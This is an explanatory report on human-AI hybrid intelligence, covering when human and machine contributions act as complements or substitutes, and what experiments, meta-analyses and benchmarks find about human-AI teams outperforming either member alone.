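# Human-AI hybrid intelligence: how human and machine labour combine, and when each makes the other more valuable

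## What hybrid intelligence means and when two inputs amplify each other

Hybrid intelligence is the joint work of people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems on one task. A hybrid system consists of a person or group and an AI system whose contributions combine into one result. For example, a radiologist may read mammograms alongside a program that marks suspicious spots, or a programmer may correct code that an AI model drafted. People can contribute judgement, verification (checking whether an output is good enough to use), some of the steps of the job, or steering (directing the AI system with goals, examples, corrections or choices). When setting up a hybrid system, it matters whether a better AI system would make the human contribution more valuable or replace it.

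Most AI systems now in use are built with machine learning. Developers start with a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and run examples through it. A procedure scores each output and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the next output scores better. Training repeats this millions of times. People do much of the work that goes into this process. *The Future of Human-AI Collaboration* (Dellermann, Calma et al., 2021) lists labelling data, tuning settings, debugging models and interpreting the patterns a model finds.

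Compute is the calculation needed to train an AI model and to run it each time someone uses it. The word also refers to the chips that do the calculation. More compute allows larger models and more training examples, so machine work can improve while the human hours on a task stay the same.

### Better than the person, better than both

Suppose a doctor alone diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly, a program alone gets 85, and the doctor gets 80 when shown the program's answers. This is human augmentation, because the hybrid does better than the person alone, even though the program alone does better still. If the doctor had reached 88, this would have been synergy, because the pair would have done better than either alone.

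Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write human augmentation and synergy as inequalities. Let X be the truth about a case, H the human's answer, A the AI's answer and F the final decision. Human augmentation means Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X). Synergy also requires Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X), which is the harder condition to meet whenever the AI is more accurate than the human. They describe synergy as notoriously difficult to achieve even when both the human and the AI are accurate.

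Testing for synergy therefore requires measuring the person alone, the AI alone, and the pair. Sometimes the AI alone cannot be measured. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, gives the example of human learning. If the outcome is how much a player learned, an AI alone has no score, so a gain over the unaided player is evidence of human augmentation but not of synergy.

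Synergy may also be temporary. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models two thresholds of AI capability. Above the first, the AI's advice improves the person's decisions, and above the second, decisions are better if the AI makes them without the person. The pair can outperform both members only if the first threshold is lower than the second, and only while the AI's capability is between them. This range narrows as the person's and the AI's information overlap more. Below it, the AI's advice does harm because the person's misuse of it outweighs what it adds.

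Both of these claims compare levels of performance. A third concerns how the value of one input changes with the amount of the other. Two inputs are complements, and amplify each other, when more of one raises the value of an extra unit of the other. They are substitutes when more of one lowers it. The literature also uses "complementarity" in another sense, so two papers can both report it and have found quite different things. In research on human-AI teams, it means that the team beats either member alone, as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets out. In research on organisations, it means that doing more of one thing raises the return to doing more of another, a definition that a review of that field, *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, takes from the economists Milgrom and Roberts.

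### When both must succeed, and when either is enough

Suppose a person succeeds at their part with probability h, a machine succeeds at its part with probability m, and the two fail independently. If both must succeed, as when a scientist has to pick a question worth answering and the machine has to answer it, the pair succeeds with probability hm. If one success is enough, as when a programmer and an AI tool look for the same bug, the probability is h + m − hm. Now suppose the person improves from h = 0.5 to h = 0.6.

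| Arrangement | Weak machine, m = 0.2 | Strong machine, m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both must succeed | 0.10 to 0.12, a gain of 0.02 | 0.45 to 0.54, a gain of 0.09 |
| Either suffices | 0.60 to 0.68, a gain of 0.08 | 0.95 to 0.96, a gain of 0.01 |

The person improves by the same amount in all four cells. When both must succeed, the machine amplifies the person, because the improvement helps only when the machine also succeeds. The gain is m times the improvement, so it grows as the machine gets better. When either suffices, the machine substitutes for the person, because the improvement helps only when the machine fails. The gain is then (1 − m) times the improvement, so it shrinks as the machine gets better.

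Independence is a strong assumption, but dropping it does not reverse the result. At the opposite extreme, the weaker member succeeds only on cases that the stronger one also gets right. If one success is enough, the pair is then exactly as good as its better member, so the person's improvement adds nothing next to a machine at 0.9. If both must succeed, the pair is as good as its worse member, so the same improvement adds its full 0.1 next to the strong machine and nothing next to the weak one.

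Economists call the first arrangement an O-ring technology, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the think tank EIG, credits the idea to a model by Michael Kremer in which one weak link lowers the value of the whole effort. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply it to jobs in which the qualities of many tasks are multiplied together, and conclude that automating one task changes the return to automating the others.

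The example also shows that synergy and complementarity are different. With h = 0.5 and m = 0.9, a pair in which either member's success is enough succeeds 95% of the time. This beats both members, so there is synergy, but the two are substitutes. If two readers could each do the whole job alone at those rates but a rule required both to be right, they would be complements, yet they would succeed only 45% of the time, less often than either reader alone. Evidence of synergy therefore doesn't establish whether two inputs are complements, or vice versa.

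A doctor and a diagnostic program can be complements or substitutes, depending on the rule for combining their judgments. Campagner and colleagues describe two such rules. "Diagnostic skepticism" declares a disease only when both doctor and program do, and "diagnostic alertness" declares it when either does. When a patient is ill, skepticism requires both to spot the disease, so a better program makes a more accurate doctor more valuable. Under alertness only one has to spot it, so a better program makes the doctor's accuracy less valuable. For healthy patients these effects are reversed, because under skepticism a single correct "no" clears them. The overall effect therefore also depends on how many of the patients are ill.

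The split can also occur within one worker's job. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model someone who improves a product in rounds. In each round the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ (gamma), carries it out, and collects a net benefit M. The process stops the first time the worker spots nothing, so the expected total is γM/(1 − γ). If M = 1, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 1 to 1.5, a gain of 0.5. With a tool that doubles M, the same increase in γ adds 1. The tool therefore makes the ability to spot improvements, which they call opportunity judgment, more valuable.

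Skill at carrying out the improvement becomes less valuable, as when design software replaces much of the value of drawing and calculating well by hand. The model assumes this substitution and derives only the gain to opportunity judgment. A third skill, knowing which action to take after a diagnosis, complements the tool as long as the tool does not lead people to cut their own effort too far. These effects alone do not determine pay, since wages also depend on how many people have the skill.

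### From symbiosis to advanced chess

The hope that people and computers would strengthen each other is nearly as old as the computer industry. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared the partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Licklider distinguished this from machines that merely extended the human arm or eye, and from "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, leaving people to do whatever the machine could not.

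In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider recorded how one "moderately technical person", Licklider himself, spent the hours meant for thinking. About 85% went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating, plotting and instructing an assistant how to plot. In one case, Licklider spent several hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. Licklider acknowledged that one person's self-observation proves little, but also remarked that clerical feasibility, more than intellectual capability, had decided which problems to attempt. This implies that clerical work and good questions are complements. If the clerical work takes less time, the quality of the questions becomes the limit, and a better question is worth more than before.

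Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. A study group on Air Force problems had guessed that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980, which left perhaps five years to build the symbiosis and fifteen to use it. Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. For example, an architect designs a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" redraws the hillside, looks up catalogue data and works out when the sun will glare off a window onto the road. Engelbart treated the trained human, language, artifacts and methods as one system, and attributed any amplified intelligence to the whole system. To test how much tools matter, Engelbart's team tied a pencil to a brick and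 found that people wrote more slowly, less precisely and, when they hurried, larger. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* traces the programme from a 1951 idea, of workers exploring a shared space of information through display terminals, to a demonstration in 1968.

Engelbart compares a human aided by a computer with an unaided human, so his claim is one of human augmentation. Nobody in 1962 had a computer that could design the building alone. He also used the word "synergism", quoting a dictionary that defined it as a total effect greater than the sum of the two effects taken separately. This test differs from beating the better member and is closer to complements. When both inputs must succeed, each alone yields nothing and the two together yield hm, which exceeds the sum. When either suffices, the pair yields h + m − hm, which is always less than the sum.

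In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match of "Advanced Chess" against Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria in León, Spain. He described it in a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books. Each player had a PC running a chess program of his choice, and both could consult a database of a few million games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics, while creativity mattered even more than usual. In the terms of Agrawal and colleagues, the program substituted for one of his skills and amplified another. Six games are weak evidence for that, and the match didn't test for synergy because no computer played alone.

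In 2005, the site Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any mix of people and machines. Teams of people and computers beat the strongest computers playing alone, including the chess supercomputer Hydra. The winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers, who beat grandmasters with better machines. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the computers' search, and concluded that a weak player with a good process beats a strong one with a poor process. This was a single event, and chess programs kept improving, which changed what a human partner could add.

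### What counts as hybrid

*Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) is the usual starting point for a formal definition. It sets three conditions. People and AI must pursue a complex goal together, so that what each does depends on the other. They must reach results that neither could have reached alone. And both must keep improving by learning from each other. These conditions exclude the common practices of using an AI forecast to inform a human decision and having people label data to train a model. The paper's main example is AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go partly from expert human moves, reached superhuman strength, and then played moves that professional players adopted. The example fits the learning condition well but the first condition badly, since no human partner shared AlphaGo's choice of moves during its matches.

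The second condition is another name for synergy. If only pairs that outperform both members count as hybrid, then every hybrid does so by definition, and there is no point in studying how often it happens. The plainer definition, contributions combined into one result, lets researchers measure how often hybrids outperform both members.

Prakash and Mathewson (2020), in *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, object to the third condition. Their example is Teachable Machine, a web tool with which a user trains an image classifier by showing it examples. Because the user learns nothing new from this, they conclude that the definition by Dellermann and colleagues excludes the tool. Yet the 2021 taxonomy that Dellermann wrote with Calma and others lists Teachable Machine as a business application of hybrid intelligence. Prakash and Mathewson call a system hybrid if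 it uses both human and machine intelligence at any point in its life, including the labelling of its training data. By that standard practically every AI system is hybrid, which they welcome because they want developers to think about people at every stage. They distinguish systems by how tightly the human and machine parts are coupled and by which part dominates. For example, the scheduling assistant Calendar.help began with human experts, moved some tasks to crowd workers and later automated a few of them, so its position on these measures changed over time.

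Writers also use related terms inconsistently. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of collaboration frameworks, notes that "augmented" and "symbiotic" intelligence are often used interchangeably, and that some writers group hybrid intelligence with symbiosis while others insist they are distinct.

Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) narrows the term differently, calling a pair hybrid only when the person's judgement forms through the machine, as when a surgeon sees organs beneath the skin in an augmented-reality overlay. A radiologist and a program that each reach a view of the same mammogram are instead "complementary". Few of the arrangements that other authors call hybrid would meet this definition, but the distinction matters in practice. A person who forms a view separately can catch the program's mistakes, but one who sees the case only as the program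 presents it is likely to repeat them, and then h + m − hm overstates how often the pair gets it right.

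## What experiments find when people and AI work together

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial, published in 2024, that scored the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians on written patient cases. Some were randomly assigned to use a large language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Working alone on the same cases, the model scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

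The model's score when working alone suggests that the tool was good but the physicians got little out of it. Without that score, a comparison of the two groups of physicians would make the tool look useless. A fair test therefore needs scores for the people alone, the model alone and the two together, all on the same cases. To test for synergy, researchers compare the pair's average with the higher of the two members' averages. When the members are close, this slightly biases the test against the pair, because every measured average contains some luck and the higher one probably contains more of it.

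Experiments measure performance in different units, such as percentages, essay grades or minutes, so reviewers convert each result into an effect size called Hedges' g to compare them. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, the typical distance of individual scores from the average. They then multiply by a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the number of participants in both groups. Suppose 20 people with AI average 75 points, 20 people without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10. The raw ratio is 0.5 and the correction is 0.98, so g is 0.49. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means that the average person with AI does better than about 69% of people without it. Because g depends on the spread of scores, the same five-point gain gives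 a larger g when participants have similar skills than when their skills vary widely.

### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, selected from 5,126, and gives more weight to more precise estimates. On average, pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is human augmentation, but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy. Judged only by what the experimenters measured, giving the job to the stronger member alone would have been better on average.

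Most of the AI in those experiments was of an older kind that classified or predicted. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, can do a much wider range of work, so the result might have changed. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published a review restricted to generative AI. It pools 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review, and AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. Pairs of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effects, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone. In those, the pair did worse than its better member would have done alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

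The intervals of the two reviews overlap, so the drop from −0.23 to −0.35 is not evidence that pairs got worse. The negative sign looks reliable. Removing eight outlying experiments shrank the 2026 figure to −0.20, which was still clearly below zero. Selective publication is an unlikely explanation, since journals would presumably favour experiments in which the pair did better. The gains over people alone are less certain. In both reviews, smaller experiments reported larger gains, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, so 0.64 and 0.53 may both be too high.

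Neither average predicts a particular case well, because sampling error explains less than 10% of the variation between results in both reviews. The reviews also leave out tasks that need both a person and an AI, which matter for synergy. Their comparison requires scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, so each must be able to attempt the task alone.

### Which experiments showed larger gains

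The clearest pattern in the 2024 review was that people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When it was classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

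The hotel result is what we would expect if people followed the AI's advice on some cases but had no skill at choosing which. The pair's accuracy would then fall between the person's and the AI's, so the pair would beat the person and lose to the AI whenever the AI was stronger. In the bird task, the pair's 90% was higher than either member's score alone, which is possible only if people can tell which pieces of advice to trust. The researchers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at this. If so, progress in AI moves tasks from the group in which pairs won to the group in which they lost, much as in the model with two thresholds of AI capability.

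Vaccaro and colleagues' review of generative AI reproduces half of the pattern. Human-AI pairs beat people by a wide margin where the AI was the stronger member. The review found no such margin where people were stronger, so the 2024 effect size for that case (g = 0.46) has not clearly carried over to newer systems.

Synergy also depended on the type of task. The 2024 figure was −0.27 for decision tasks, where participants choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for creation tasks, where they write or draw something open-ended. The creation figure rests on 34 effects and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is too large to be chance. One possible reason is that writing combines parts that need insight with many routine parts, which can be left to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the entire decision, and the person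 then made the final one. Relative strength could also explain the difference. In the 2026 data, the AI was much better than people at decision tasks and about equal to them at creation tasks, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

If duplicated work is the problem, dividing the work should help. The 2024 review contained only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their pooled g for synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether there was synergy. By 2026 more evidence was available, and experiments with some division of labour showed more human augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031).

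These are associations, because nobody assigned division of labour to experiments at random, and researchers who split a job probably chose one that splits cleanly. The analysis tests one characteristic at a time, so it cannot separate the effect of dividing the labour from the effects of the task, the participants or the AI. It also does not correct for the number of characteristics tested. If a dozen independent characteristics had no effect, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold. A p-value of 0.031 from 54 experiments is a reason to run a controlled comparison. The same caution applies to explanations of the AI's output, which made no difference in 2024 and were associated with greater human augmentation in 2026.

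Automation adds its own sources of error. The agents began with 1,759 records and followed citations until they had 15,495. They cut these to 2,403 by screening titles and abstracts, then read the papers they could find and kept 420. At each stage, the researchers checked 30 papers and had an AI agent from a different developer's model family re-examine 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include or exclude, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted data.

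Samples of 30 are too small to rule out frequent errors. Finding none in 30 papers is compatible with errors in nearly one paper in ten. If the 10% disagreement on screening decisions held for all 15,495 records, it would affect about 1,500 papers, several times the number the review kept. The paper describes the disagreements as borderline calls. An agent might also confuse two experimental groups, or miss that a lower score is better when the outcome is an error rate, and either mistake could reverse the sign of an effect. Two models from different developers may misread the same ambiguous paper in the same way. Such errors matter more for synergy than for human augmentation, because a few bad entries have more influence among 171 effects than among 1,955.

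### A case where the pair won

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom played a game about managing the stock of a single product. In each round, players saw the stock on hand, past demand, the date and a product description, then decided how many units to order. Shipments could arrive late or never. Players earned a margin on every unit sold and paid a storage cost on every unit left over, so ordering too little or too much reduced their profit.

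Participants had help from a standard stock-control algorithm and a language model. The algorithm estimated demand from past sales and recommended an order. The language model used that recommendation and the product description to propose its own order, with reasons. Each participant played three games based on real sales data, each under a different arrangement, and the researchers randomised which arrangement went with which game.

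With only the algorithm's advice, people scored 0.466 on a normalised measure of profit. When they also saw the language model's proposal and still made the final decision, they scored 0.534. The better of the two alone, person or model, scored 0.484, so the pair's gain was about 10%. When the model placed the orders and the person could give it written guidance every four rounds, the score was 0.464, no better than people without the model. In this experiment, occasional guidance worked less well than control over each order, though the paper notes that a stronger model or a better channel for guidance could change this.

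Even when working "alone", the person and the language model each had the algorithm's recommendation. The experiment had no group of people working without help, so it shows synergy between people and a language model when both have the same conventional tool.

An average gain of this kind can also appear when no pair does better than its stronger member would alone. Suppose the AI scores 70, half the people score 60 alone and the other half score 90, so the human average is 75. If the weaker people copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the pairs score 70 and 90. Their average is 80, which is higher than both the human average and the AI's score.

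A person's benchmark is the better of their solo score and the AI's score. Baek and colleagues could not check directly who beat their benchmark when working with the AI, because nobody played the same game both with and without it. Instead, they proved a lower bound on the share of people who did. If 70% of benchmarks are at or below some score t, but only 30% of the scores people achieve with the AI are, then at least 40% of people must have a benchmark at or below t and a score with the AI above t. Choosing the t with the largest gap gives the strongest bound. For the three games, the bounds were 60%, 30% and 36% of participants. The average gains over the benchmark were 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022, and only the first was distinguishable from zero.

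The records show that people helped by raising orders after sudden jumps in demand that the model had underestimated, and by cutting orders for a blazer over the summer. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit. The model detected this only some of the time, and players ordered more when it didn't.

The model improved on the algorithm by making these same kinds of judgement. The person and the model reasoned similarly and caught some of each other's misses, so this is close to a case where only one of them needs to succeed. If the model always spotted lost shipments, the player would have less to add.

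### Who gains

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Alone, people got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o got 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points. Working with Llama raised it by 16, which is more surprising because Llama alone did worse than the average participant. People also improved on questions that the models could not answer alone, so they cannot simply have been copying.

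The study then estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and their ability to solve them with AI, adjusting for question difficulty. A model with two abilities predicted unseen answers more accurately than a model with one. The two abilities were related, with a correlation of 0.64 at most, but the best solo performers were not always the best with AI. As the AI became more capable, solo ability mattered less and collaborative ability mattered more. In this report's terms, AI was a substitute for solo ability and a complement to collaborative ability. People who were better at working out what the AI knew had higher collaborative ability but were no better at solving problems alone.

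Riedl and Weidmann ran part of the same analysis on an older dataset of 1,621 people who received the AI's advice with an explanation but could not reply to it. These human-AI pairs did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. This suggests that conversation itself helps people catch errors, but the tasks and AI systems also differed, which could also explain the difference.

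### Scoring the pair

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and nearly all of these test the model alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that this pushes research towards replacing people, and propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve the task together. In the design described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, an evaluation specifies who the human is, what interface the person and the AI share, and how to score the result.

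The score is a function Y = f(K, L), where K is the budget of tokens (the small chunks of text a language model processes) and L is minutes of human time. The three scores of a fair test are f(0, L) for people alone, f(K, 0) for AI alone and f(K, L) for both together. The lab also recommends reporting how much Y rises with one more minute or one more token.

Measuring this function at several budgets would show directly whether human time and machine work are complements. Suppose that going from 10 to 20 human minutes raises the score from 50 to 56 with a small token budget, and from 70 to 80 with a large one. The extra minutes add 6 points in the first case and 10 in the second, so the inputs are complements. If the second gain were only from 70 to 72, they would be substitutes. An ordinary three-way test cannot show this, because it uses only one amount of each input besides zero. The lab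 had not yet published its own evaluations, which it described as in preparation.

The main obstacle to testing AI systems with people is cost. Recruiting participants is slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed set of questions, and the results are harder to reproduce. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose three tiers of testing. Developers would first screen models without users, then refine them with AI stand-ins for users, and recruit real participants only for systems close to release. They concede that the stand-ins probably underrepresent human biases and fatigue, and that some systems, such as driverless cars, need rigorous testing on their own.

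Their case depends on solo scores being a poor guide to how well a model helps. Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CentaurBench*, using models as both helper and worker. An assistant model either did a work task itself or wrote guidance for a weaker "worker" model that then did it, and a panel of language models judged the results. On five of seven tasks, the model that was best at doing the work was not the best at helping. On three tasks, the worker did better with no help than with guidance from any assistant model. A person might use the same guidance differently, so this is evidence about the middle tier only.

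*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is a programming benchmark built from 45 problem templates. The problems include vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code, plus enough tedious work to make solving them by hand slow. Forty-five students and recent graduates, all regular users of coding assistants, each did two tasks without AI and two with it, in a balanced order. They solved 18.9% of the tasks alone (17 of 90 attempts) and 31.1% with AI (28 of 90). The AI, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 0.67% on its own. The benefit was largest on the hardest tasks, where people solved 2 of 30 alone and 7 of 30 with AI.

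The AI scored near zero by design. Luo and colleagues accepted a template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its trial versions and each of a set of leading models at most 10%. With the AI's score that low, a team outperforms both its members if it outperforms the person working alone. The benchmark therefore measures human augmentation on tasks that the AI of the day could not do alone, and its figures cannot show how common synergy is in programming in general. Luo and colleagues say that the need for collaboration depends on the model, and theirs dated from July 2025. A rerun with current models would show how many of the 45 templates still need a person.

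### What a synergy score leaves out

Some researchers doubt that synergy is the right target. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that researchers can compute it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to follow the AI's advice on a current patient. It also doesn't show whether a past result will still hold after the AI is updated or its users have learned how it behaves.

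Synergy is also purely relative. A poor reader and a poor program can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. A flawless program rules it out, because no team can beat a perfect score. An overall gain can also hide a loss for one group of patients. The paper recommends treating synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as validation, training and monitoring, and advises regulators against requiring it.

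The after-the-fact objection applies equally to any measure of accuracy, including the AI's own, yet people still measure accuracy. The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. Ferrario and colleagues propose a net gain, Δ − λc, where Δ (delta) is the reduction in error compared with the better member alone, c is the cost of the interaction, and λ (lambda) is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that an institution would accept. Suppose an AI makes 12 errors in 100 cases, and an expert who spends three minutes on each case brings this down to 10. That is synergy if the expert alone makes more than 10. But the expert spends five hours removing two errors, which is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth two and a half hours of expert time. That may well be the case in a cancer clinic but is unlikely when sorting customer emails.

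Most experiments give no figure for c. The profit formula in the inventory game includes the cost of storing unsold stock but not the cost of the players' time. Many of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis measure only overall accuracy, and the meta-analysis recommends also reporting completion time, financial cost and the consequences of different kinds of error. Counting the consequences of errors can favour the human even where average accuracy doesn't, if a person prevents a few rare and very expensive mistakes.

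Measuring time can also reveal a benefit that accuracy misses. If people using AI do work of the same quality in half the time, g for quality is zero. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes an experiment that paid experienced professionals $15 for each work task, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor contract, and another $15 if expert graders rated the result at least 5 out of 7. Those with access to AI earned 81% more per minute. This gain is human augmentation, measured in a unit that reflects both speed and quality. Testing for synergy in the same unit would also require a price for the AI working alone.

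## Combining a human and a machine judgement on the same case

When a person and a program judge the same case, someone or some formula has to combine their answers into one. The possible gain in accuracy depends on whether they err on the same cases. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 20 of 100 cases and a program misdiagnoses 15. A perfect referee, who always picked the right answer when either had it, would get 85 cases right if the program's mistakes all fell among the doctor's, the same as the program alone. The referee would get about 97 right if the mistakes were independent, because both would be wrong on about 3 cases, and 100 if the two never erred on the same case.

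Neither the doctor's accuracy nor the program's changes across the three versions, so accuracy alone does not show what they could gain from each other. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures the overlap between their mistakes as a covariance, which is the share of cases that both get wrong minus the share they would both get wrong if their mistakes were independent. The covariance is 0 when the mistakes are independent, and 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.12 when the program's mistakes all fall among the doctor's.

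### Error correlation and the accuracy gap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated how much human and machine errors overlap in a picture-sorting task. They took 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and distorted each one at four levels of noise. A group of 145 people sorted the pictures and rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same pictures and gave a probability for every category. Almost all the people misclassified some pictures that few of the programs got wrong, and the reverse was true of other pictures.

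The researchers modelled each judge as receiving a noisy signal about every category, then estimated how closely two judges' signals were correlated. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. It was only about 0.4 between a person and a program, so a program gave a person a more independent second opinion than another person did.

Independence is not enough if one judge is much weaker. Let h and m be the strengths of the person's and the program's signals, meaning how well each separates the right category from the wrong ones, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation. If both signals are equally noisy, the best possible combination has a strength r given by

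r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²).

Two people with equally strong signals (h = m = 1) and a correlation of ρ = 0.7 have a combined r² of 1.18. A person and an equally strong program, with ρ = 0.4, have 1.43. If the program's strength falls to 0.7, the mixed pair has only 1.11, so a second person would be the better partner. With these correlations, a person and a program do better than both two people and two programs only while the program's signal is between about 0.79 and 1.27 times as strong as the person's. Even with no correlation between the person and the program, that range only widens to between 0.42 and 2.38.

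This is a harder test than synergy, since it compares the mixed pair with two people and with two programs. Synergy is easier to reach under the formula, which can be rewritten as r² = h² + (m − ρh)²/(1 − ρ²). The added term is never negative, so a second opinion never makes the best possible combination worse. Finding that combination requires knowing both strengths and the correlation, which Steyvers and colleagues could estimate from pictures with known answers. A doctor looking at a program's output usually has no such set of known answers.

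Confidence ratings make up for part of this. At the heaviest distortion, combining only the person's and the program's answers was right 63.6% of the time. Adding the person's confidence rating (low, medium or high) raised this to 68.6%, and adding the program's probabilities instead raised it to 70.7%.

### Why confidence can mislead

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that it is not safe to follow the more confident of two judges, even when both are calibrated. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the patients given a 90% chance of disease turn out to be ill. The following table shows how a doctor and a program could both be calibrated on the same 100 patients and still mislead anyone who combined their answers.

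| Doctor's probability of illness | Program's probability of illness | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 72 | 72 |
| 90% | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 8 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 12 | 4 |

Suppose a doctor and a program each estimate the chance that each of 100 patients is ill. The doctor gives 80 patients a 90% chance, and 72 of them are ill. The doctor gives the other 20 a 20% chance, and 4 of them are ill. The program's figures are the same, but it disagrees with the doctor about 16 patients, all of whom are healthy. Each of them alone classifies 88 patients correctly. If a clinic follows whichever is more confident, it accepts the 90% estimate for those 16 patients and classifies only 80 of the 100 correctly. Averaging the two probabilities gives those 16 patients a 55% chance, so the clinic still classifies them as ill and again gets 80 right.

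More generally, the theorem shows that any fixed rule that uses only the judges' probabilities will in some situations do worse than the less accurate judge, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The exception is when a judge is completely certain. A calibrated judge who gives 100% is always right, whereas one who gives 95% may be wrong in exactly the cases where the other disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one judge decide and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes.

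Their result describes the worst case and does not show how often such failures occur. It also shows two ways to prevent them. One is for the judges to be independent, which makes majority votes work in Condorcet's jury theorem, but nobody can guarantee this for a person and a program. The other is to keep a record of both judges' past answers and the outcomes. A clinic with such a record would notice that patients were healthy whenever the two disagreed, and by acting on this it would classify 96 of the 100 correctly. A doctor who re-examines the patient also has more to go on than two probabilities, so the result does not rule out good human referees.

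### When overriding the AI pays

Campagner and colleagues derive the condition under which a person who makes the final decision with an AI's help is right more often than the AI alone. For each case they record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. Suppose for now that when the person and the AI agree, the final decision is the answer they share. The team's result can then differ from the AI's only where the person overrode the AI. An override is justified if the person was right and the AI wrong, and unjustified if the person was wrong and the AI right. Each justified override gains the team one correct case relative to the AI, and each unjustified one loses it one. The team therefore beats the AI exactly when justified overrides outnumber unjustified ones.

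Similarly, the team beats the person working alone exactly when switching to the AI's answer corrects more of the person's mistakes than it introduces. Synergy requires the team to beat both the person and the AI working alone, so both conditions must hold.

In practice people sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI both gave. This costs the team a case if the shared answer was right and gains one if it was wrong. The penalty for departing from agreement is the number of losses of this kind minus the number of gains, and it counts equally against both comparisons:

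- team's score − AI's score = justified overrides − unjustified overrides − penalty
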